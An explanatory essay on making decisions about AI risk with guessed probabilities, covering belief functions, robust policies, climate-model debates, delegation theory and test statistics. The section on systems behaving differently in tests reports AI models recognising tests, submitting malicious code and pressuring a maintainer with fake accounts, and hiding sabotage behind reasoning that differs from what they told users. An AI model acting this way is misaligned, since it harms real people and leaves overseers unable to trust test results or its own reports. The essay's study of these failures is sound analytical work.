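His example is a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You could say the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you have evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank and the other four could all have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

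An expert on AI can likewise divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: confidence that there will be a catastrophe, confidence that there won't be, and ignorance. Suppose expert A is 15% confident of a catastrophe and expert B 20%, and both are confident for the rest that it won't happen. One way to combine their views is Yager's rule:

1. Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
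2. Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
3. They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 and its Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility both become 0.03 / 0.71 ≈ 0.042.

The result changes completely if the experts meant that they simply didn't know about the remaining 85% and 80%:

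| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It won't happen" | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| "I don't know" | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

The Belief in the last row is about ten times as high as in the first, although the experts' confidence in catastrophe is the same in both. This is a good reason to ask the experts what they meant. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

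The answers could show what people disagree about. In one study, a group worried about AI put the risk of extinction at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn converts his three numbers into a probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing the confidence in catastrophe by the sum of the confidences for and against it. Both groups could therefore have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics' confidence against it were 0.4995 and the worried group's were 0.0015. They would then disagree only about how good the evidence against catastrophe is.

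However, the formula fails when there is no evidence on one side. An expert who is 20% confident of a catastrophe and has no evidence about the rest gets a probability of 0.2 / 0.2, or 100%. The two combination rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Two AI experts have probably read many of the same papers, so the 0.32 in the last row may count the same evidence twice. Lohn suggests a kind of averaging for such cases. He also admits that the different rules can give strange results and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

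The two numbers also don't determine what a government should do, because measuring ignorance doesn't settle who should bear its consequences. Lohn thinks a high Plausibility could motivate "more aggressive policy action", whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat the same ignorance as a reason not to restrict AI.

### Policies that work across a range

A government can also use a range of probabilities, much as the reviewers of the first nuclear study preferred bounds to a single estimate. The rule that is worth its cost when the probability is above 0.2% is justified throughout a range of 0.5% to 5%. A range of 0.01% to 5% doesn't settle whether to adopt the rule, because some of its values fall below 0.2%.

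When the range doesn't settle the question, the government can look for a policy that does acceptably well across the whole range. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Compulsory testing of AI models would cost $5 billion and lower the chance of the catastrophe by 30%, while strict limits on AI development would cost $200 billion and halve that chance. The table shows the cost of each policy plus the remaining expected damage, in billions of dollars.

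| Chance of catastrophe without a policy | No policy | Testing | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 5.7 | 200.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 75 | 250 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 705 | 700 |

Testing is at most $5 billion worse than the best option, while having no policy can be $300 billion worse and strict limits can be about $200 billion worse. A government could therefore choose testing without agreeing on whether the chance is 0.01% or 10%.

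But this method still depends on guesses. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and testing lowers it by only 5%, testing is $255 billion worse than strict limits. And if the table includes a 50% chance, testing does much worse than strict limits there even if it works as well as first assumed. The government no longer has to agree on the probability of catastrophe, but it has to agree on which probabilities to consider and how well each policy works. The effect of testing is at least easier to study than the probability of extinction.

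Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, but they add that a policy should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The testing rule doesn't meet this condition unless it has other benefits, such as catching ordinary faults, because it costs more than it saves when the chance is 0.01%. Most insurance would fail too, since a household that never has a fire would have been better off without it. The condition makes sense for choosing the first measures to take, because people can support them without settling the argument about catastrophe. But requiring every government measure to meet it amounts to assuming that the risk is negligible.

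### The same dispute about climate models

Economists have argued for years about a similar problem with integrated assessment models. These combine a model of the climate with one of the economy to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck opened the abstract of a 2013 article by saying that these models tell us "very little" about climate policy.

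Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, objects that modellers choose key inputs arbitrarily and can get almost any result they want. One such input is the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 5% a year, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as about $8 today, and at 1% as about $370. William Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern used a low one and recommended policies that imply more than $200. They used different models, but Pindyck argues that the discount rate explains most of the difference.

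The equations are uncertain too. Nordhaus's model relates lost output to the square of the rise in temperature, but Pindyck sees no theory or data favouring the square over the cube. Suppose two simple versions, one using the square and the other the cube, both predict a 2% loss at 2°C. At 6°C, the first predicts a loss of about 16% and the second about 36%.

Pindyck adds that Monte Carlo simulation can't fix this, since the modeller would be drawing values from arbitrary distributions and putting them into an arbitrary equation. In a later passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he recommends changing the key inputs one at a time and showing the effect of each change, which he considers more informative and easier to follow.

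Pindyck still wants to use probabilities. He proposes asking experts how likely climate change is to cause economic catastrophes of various sizes, and putting their answers into a very simple calculation. In his example, a 20% chance of losing 10% of output, a 10% chance of losing 30%, and a 5% chance of losing 50% give an expected loss of 7.5%. He prefers this method because everyone can see that the numbers are opinions, whereas a complicated computer model makes the modeller's opinion look like science. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this kind of number for AI.

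In *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Metcalf and Stock (2017) reply that policymakers need a number and some measure of its uncertainty. In 2006, the US agency that sets fuel economy standards decided that the benefit of lower carbon emissions was too uncertain to value, and left it out of its calculations. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that this was arbitrary, because the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of a $14 estimate of worldwide damage and a low estimate of zero for damage to the United States alone.

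That average was no less arbitrary than many placeholders, but it gave critics something to improve. From 2009, a group of government departments worked out an official value from three models, and updated it in 2013 and 2016. The last update raised the central estimate for 2020 to 65% above the group's first one. Metcalf and Stock think of the social cost of carbon as a process for revising an estimate, not as a fixed number. That is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't address Pindyck's complaint about the discount rate. The official central estimate used 3%, which he describes as a figure the group's members "could all live with".

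The court's reasoning is harder to apply to AI. The court could reject a value of zero for cutting carbon dioxide emissions because each extra ton does some damage. People disagree about whether limits on AI development reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to increase it. To value such a limit, an official would have to estimate both the chance of catastrophe and the chance that the limit backfires.

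## When does a model with guessed inputs improve a decision to delegate to AI?

A company considering the research assistant can choose which tasks to hand over, which permissions to grant and which checks to add. For example, it could let the summarizer work alone but have an engineer approve every deployment. A model with guessed inputs is useful if it helps the company choose among such options, even if the model's total is wrong.

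The decision requires comparing delegation with what would happen otherwise. The Delegation Risk Framework puts the expected harm from buggy code at $1,000 a month, but human engineers deploy bugs too. If their rate were 4%, compared with 5% for the AI, delegating the work would add only $200. A risk budget also leaves out the benefits. An expected harm of $1,770 a month may be worth accepting for an assistant that saves $20,000 a month, but not for one that saves $1,000.

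### Accuracy, alignment and reach

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) weigh how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match those of the person delegating, and what options it has (its "reach"). People often delegate to agents whose aims differ somewhat from their own. For example, a financial adviser charges fees that clients would rather not pay, but may still leave them richer.

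In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points. The average is 2, so she would open it. She could instead let Bob decide, who knows one of the two values that aren't in the box. But his aims differ from hers, because opening the box gives him either 4 points more than Alice or 3 points fewer, with equal probability. Over the 12 possible cases, Alice averages 1.92 points if Bob decides. She would average 2.33 if he had the same information and shared her aims. His information would gain her 0.33 points, but his different aims lose her 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

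In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would never open it, because the average is −$12.50. Bob can again rule out a value, but he values money by its square root and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him. In dollars, this is wrong, because Bob's choices earn her about $23 on average, so she loses about $27 after paying him. Their scoring method counts each loss that Bob avoids as a gain, and the fee makes those avoided losses look larger. Their broader point still holds, because hiring Bob would be worthwhile at any fee below about $23 even though his aims differ from Alice's.

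Reach can matter as much as accuracy or alignment. Suppose Alice and Bob think alike and want the same things, but Alice faces one of three boxes at random while Bob faces one of five, including two that are always worth opening. Alice averages 0.67 points and Bob averages 1.9. If the extra boxes offered only bad choices, Bob would do worse. Reach is also the easiest of the three for a company to control, because the company decides which permissions an AI system gets.

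Herrmann and colleagues prove that letting an agent make every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Anyone willing to delegate that much must agree with the agent's preferences once they know its beliefs and aims. Delegating one kind of task requires much less, because the agent only has to do better on average. A company should therefore ask whether a system is good enough for a particular job, rather than whether it is trustworthy in general.

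This account still requires guesses, because Alice needs probabilities for Bob's beliefs and aims. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn these by trial and error, but admit that this works less well as the stakes rise. For example, a company can learn from a hundred bad summaries, but that many security breaches might put it out of business.

### How much information to give an AI system

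In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) calculate the best and worst results an AI system could produce and let the person delegating decide how much weight to put on each. This avoids having to estimate the probability that the system is misaligned.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system choose which patients to treat. A treatment that helps counts as 1, one that harms counts as −1, and no treatment counts as 0. The hospital knows that 4/9 of the patients would benefit. Treating everyone would do more harm than good, so without AI the hospital would treat nobody and score 0.

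Now suppose the system sees complete records and has to treat exactly 4/9 of the patients. If it wants to help, it picks everyone who would benefit and scores 4/9. If it wants to do harm, it picks only patients who would be harmed and scores −4/9. A cautious hospital that puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case gets

5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9 = −1/9

so it shouldn't use the system. Letting the system treat fewer patients doesn't solve the problem, because the possible gain and the possible loss shrink together.

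Limiting the system's information can help. Suppose the records can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can't identify any group in which fewer than a third would. The system may treat 1/6 of the patients. The best score is now 1/6, and the worst is −1/18, because at least a third of the treated patients still benefit. The weighted result is 1/36, which is better than treating nobody. With the limit on information, the hospital can put a weight of up to 3/4 on the worst case and still use the system, whereas without it the weight must be below 1/2.

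Fudenberg and Liang also find that AI is most worth using where the hospital is least sure what to do. In their example, treatment would help 10% of patients in one age group, 44% in another and 70% in a third. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it stops using AI for the 10% group first and for the 44% group last.

The weight of 5/8 affects the decision exactly as a 5/8 chance of the worst case would, but it isn't a probability. It reflects how cautious the hospital wants to be, which the hospital is entitled to choose, even though it can't choose how likely an AI system is to be hostile. It is harder for the hospital to know that the records can't reveal more than intended, since a capable system may infer a lot from a doctor's notes. The model also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which doesn't fit an AI system that deploys code. Still, a software company can use the idea by giving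 such a system the code it needs but not passwords or customer records, which would help it do harm much more than they would help it work.

### What Google DeepMind's researchers would assess

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes assessing a task on eleven characteristics, without calculating an expected loss. The characteristics are complexity, criticality (how bad a failure would be), uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources needed, constraints such as laws, verifiability, reversibility, subjectivity, and how much sensitive background information the task requires.

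These characteristics determine how much freedom an agent gets. Routine, reversible tasks can come with standing permissions. For high-stakes tasks, the agent gets access only while the task requires it, and a person may have to approve its actions. If nobody can check a task's result, Tomašev and colleagues would split the task into smaller parts until somebody can check each one. An agent that hands part of its work to another agent should pass on only the permissions that part requires, and the system should withdraw them automatically if something suspicious happens.

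The design alone doesn't show that using it would reduce harm. It also leads to different priorities from the Delegation Risk Framework's example, in which buggy code accounts for ten times as much expected harm as malicious code. An assessor who looked at criticality and reversibility would probably worry about malicious code first, because a company can fix a bug but can't recall stolen data. The example puts bugs first only because it uses a placeholder of 0.0001 for malicious code.

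### Stress-testing the research assistant

One way to test a placeholder is to calculate its break-even value, at which the best decision changes. Without malicious code, the assistant's expected harm is $1,670 a month. That leaves $330 of the $2,000 budget. Since malicious code would cost $1 million, the assistant breaks its budget if the probability is above

330 / 1,000,000 = 0.00033

This is only 3.3 times the placeholder. The table gives the same calculation for each input, with the other five unchanged.

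| Harm mode | Placeholder | Breaks the budget above | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 0.05 | 0.0615 | 1.2 |
| Excessive permissions | 0.005 | 0.0073 | 1.5 |
| Misrepresented paper | 0.02 | 0.066 | 3.3 |
| Malicious code | 0.0001 | 0.00033 | 3.3 |
| Leaked data | 0.001 | 0.0056 | 5.6 |
| Misrouted task | 0.01 | 0.125 | 12.5 |

If all six probabilities are too low, an error of just 13% puts the total over budget. Nobody can guess such numbers to within 13%, so the total may be over budget even if the guesses are reasonable. If each placeholder is a median that could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, the average total is about $2,210, because tripling a value adds more than dividing it by 3 removes.

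The ranking of which agent needs attention first is also unreliable. The code deployer ranks above the coordinator, with expected harm of $1,100 against $520, but the order reverses if the coordinator's chance of granting excessive permissions is above 0.0108 instead of 0.005. If the six probabilities are each uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are unrelated, this order is wrong about 20% of the time. Nuclear regulators allowed comparisons when the same errors affected both sides, but a programming bug and a mistaken grant of permissions have little in common, so their estimates probably don't share the same errors.

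Next comes the verifier that stops 99% of malicious deployments. If p is the monthly probability of malicious code, the verifier saves

0.99 × p × $1,000,000

a month, and it is worth buying if it costs less than that. With the placeholder, this is $99. If p could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.01, the saving could be anywhere from about $10 to $9,900. The 99% is also a guess, and a system that is trying to hide malicious code may get past the verifier more often than ordinary tests suggest.

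Some numbers in the example don't affect any decision. The framework multiplies the human's trust in the coordinator (0.95) by the coordinator's trust in the deployer (0.85) to get 0.81. Changing this number doesn't make any option better or worse, so a team can leave it out.

### When a guess is good enough

A guess is good enough if every plausible value leads to the same choice. If the verifier costs $5 a month, it pays for itself when the chance of malicious code is above one in 200,000. A team that agrees the chance is higher than that should buy it, and doesn't need to settle whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 100. If the verifier costs $500 a month, the break-even chance is about one in 2,000, which falls between those two estimates, so the guess doesn't settle whether to buy it.

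The plausible range is a judgement, but people can often rule out extreme values even when they can't defend a single number. The team should ask for the range before revealing the break-even value, because seeing that value first could anchor people's answers.

Changing the inputs one at a time can miss combinations that reverse a ranking. If the chance of buggy code is half its placeholder value and the chance of excessive permissions is double, the deployer's expected harm falls to $600 and the coordinator's rises to $1,020. A team can use the model to decide what to fix first only if the ranking stays the same when inputs change together like this.

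When the choice changes within the plausible range, the model may still show which measurement would settle it. The most useful measurement here is the rate of buggy code, because it is closest to its break-even value and bugs are common enough to count. If about 1,400 test deployments had a bug rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval would end just below the break-even value of 6.15%, and the company would know that this input alone doesn't break the budget. If no affordable measurement could change the choice, more modelling won't help.

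These checks don't catch a harm that the model leaves out or a mistake in the calculation. A company can protect itself against both by limiting how much it can lose and making sure it can undo the damage. It can recover from relying on a badly wrong model if the worst loss is $10,000 and it can restore its systems from a backup. But if the worst loss would bankrupt the company, a low expected harm based on guesses isn't a good enough reason to go ahead.

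### What a measurement is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from measuring an uncertain input first. Suppose the verifier costs $500 a month, and the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the monthly probability of malicious code is 0.0001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.002.

- At 0.0001, the verifier saves $99, so buying it loses $401 a month.
- At 0.002, it saves $1,980, so buying it gains $1,480 a month.

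Without more information, the average result of buying is

0.8 × (−401) + 0.2 × 1,480 ≈ −$25

so the company shouldn't buy the verifier. If it could learn the true probability first, it would buy the verifier only in the dangerous case and gain 0.2 × $1,480 = $296 a month on average. No test can be worth more than that.

A real test is imperfect. Suppose the company simulates 1,500 months of work and buys the verifier if it sees any malicious code. This would detect the dangerous case 95% of the time, but the company would also buy the verifier unnecessarily in 14% of safe cases. The test is worth about $237 a month, or $2,840 over a year.

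That comes to $1.89 per simulated month, which is probably less than each simulation costs, so testing isn't worthwhile for this company. But if a thousand companies use the same AI system and face the same choice, one shared test would be worth up to $2.8 million to them combined. That is a good reason for developers or public institutes to run such tests, as long as the results apply to all those companies.

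The 80% and 20% are also guesses. If the dangerous case had a 5% chance, perfect information would be worth only $74 a month. At 25%, it would be worth about $300, because the company would then buy the verifier without testing, and perfect information could keep it from buying one it didn't need.

### What it costs to replace a guess

For rare failures, the number of tests grows very quickly. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

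(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to sets of harmful requests that testers send to language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass such a test 59% of the time, and would pass the largest set in that review, with 2,100 prompts, about 12% of the time.

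Supporting the 0.0001 placeholder takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the placeholder is a monthly probability, each trial has to represent a month of work, so the trials must simulate 2,500 years in total. A system whose true probability of failure is exactly 0.0001 has only a 5% chance of passing. It would have to be about ten times safer to have a 75% chance.

The company can run fewer trials if it only tests whether the probability of failure is below the break-even value of 0.00033, which takes about 9,100 clean trials. It can also test the steps of a failure separately. Suppose malicious code needs two steps, and testers can start the system at either one. About 300 clean trials of each step would show, with at least 90% confidence, that both probabilities are below 1% and their product is below 0.0001. Testing steps separately works only if the artificial starting point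 resembles one that the system would really reach. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical guarantees for agents that work in several steps.

Counting trials properly can be difficult. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report results at or near zero. Some developers gave a system up to 30 attempts at each task and counted tasks, so neither the number of attempts nor the number of tasks can go directly into the rule of three. A 0% reported without the number of trials might also be a small rate rounded down.

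Some test runs end before anyone can tell whether they would have caused harm. *agent-risk* (2026) proves that if too much depends on how those runs would have continued in real use, no valid test can reliably certify a low rate of harm, no matter how many trials it includes.

Tests can also help estimate how often harm modes missing from the list will occur. Suppose 1,000 test sessions turn up a dozen kinds of failure, four of which happened only once. A standard estimate of the chance that the next session brings a new kind is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits for this chance that stay valid no matter when the tester stops. Using such estimates is much better than assuming that the list is complete, but they too work only if real sessions resemble the test sessions.

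### When systems behave differently in tests

All of these calculations fail if an AI system recognises a test and behaves better because of it. Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Then 30,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 3,000 trials it doesn't recognise, and the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate is 0.001 instead of 0.0001. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

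Research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026 shows that this is a practical problem. In a hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

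A company can't use 21% as its chance of malicious code, because AISI gave the model a hacking task, allowed internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. But if the units were comparable, ordinary working conditions would have to reduce the rate by a factor of more than 600 to keep the research assistant within its risk budget. They may well do so, but someone would need to provide evidence of it.

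*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this apparently rapid progress came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs.

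A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise the measured attack rate as well as lower it. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have attacked less often if it had treated the targets as real.

The rate of misbehaviour also depends on what a system can do. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of its task. It might behave worse in a company that gave it the necessary access. Giving a system more access can therefore raise both the probability and the size of a harm, which a simple risk model treats as separate inputs.

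Asking the system isn't a reliable substitute for testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm somebody, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also edited its summary of earlier work to include an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

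In separate tests, AISI checked an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for sabotage. In 65% of the cases where the model continued sabotage it had already reasoned about, its reasoning didn't match what it presented to users. A tester who relied on the model's own account could record such runs as free of sabotage.

Test failures are therefore stronger evidence than test successes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. A company can use a failure to reject a placeholder that is too low, but passing the tests supports a low placeholder only if the company has good reason to think the system didn't recognise them as tests.

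### Numbers as cover

A manager who already wants the research assistant can usually find inputs that justify it. If an engineer estimates a 7% chance of buggy code, the total is $2,170, which is over budget. Changing the estimate to 6% lowers the total to $1,970, which is within budget. Nobody can prove that 6% is wrong, and the approved total looks more objective than the manager's preference.

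A single small change to a placeholder can reverse a model's answer, so a manager can choose the number that justifies a decision. This is a serious objection to such models. But a manager can justify a decision just as easily with phrases such as "low risk" and "strong safeguards", which are harder to check. If the manager changes an input to 6%, a colleague can at least ask why and point out that the decision reverses at 6.15%.

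A company can make the abuse harder by setting the budget first and letting someone who doesn't benefit from the project choose the inputs. It should also write down beforehand which values would lead it to say no. If managers can't name any, the calculation isn't informing their decision and they should stop presenting it as a reason.

### Limits that need no probabilities

A company can often avoid arguing about probabilities by limiting what an AI system can do. Suppose new code first runs for 1% of customers, and an automatic check restores the old version if something goes wrong. If this cuts the damage from malicious code from $1 million to $10,000, the probability at which the expected damage exceeds the budget rises from 0.00033 to 0.033. A placeholder that was uncomfortably close to the old threshold is now 330 times smaller than the new one. The same precaution also reduces the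 damage from ordinary bugs.

A gradual release reduces the damage from bad code while keeping most of the benefit of good code, whereas the limit on the number of treatments in the hospital example reduced the gain and the loss together. Tomašev and colleagues' rule about passing on permissions has a similar advantage. If the coordinator can hand out only the access a task needs, a mistake does less damage and the work still gets done.

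Such limits aren't perfect. Restoring old code doesn't undo a data theft, so the company also has to block the deployer's access to customer records. More capable systems may get around limits that stop today's systems. A person who approves hundreds of harmless deployments may also stop reading them carefully.

Limits also cost money, and the probabilities matter again when a limit is expensive. If an engineer spends half an hour reviewing each of 20 deployments a month, at $100 an hour, the reviews cost $1,000. With the placeholder values, the code deployer's expected harm is $1,100, so the reviews would have to prevent 91% of it to break even. If malicious code is ten times as likely as the placeholder, the expected harm is $2,000 and the reviews would have to prevent only half of it. A company therefore needs some idea of how likely malicious code is before it decides on the reviews,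 but not before it adopts a gradual release that costs almost nothing.
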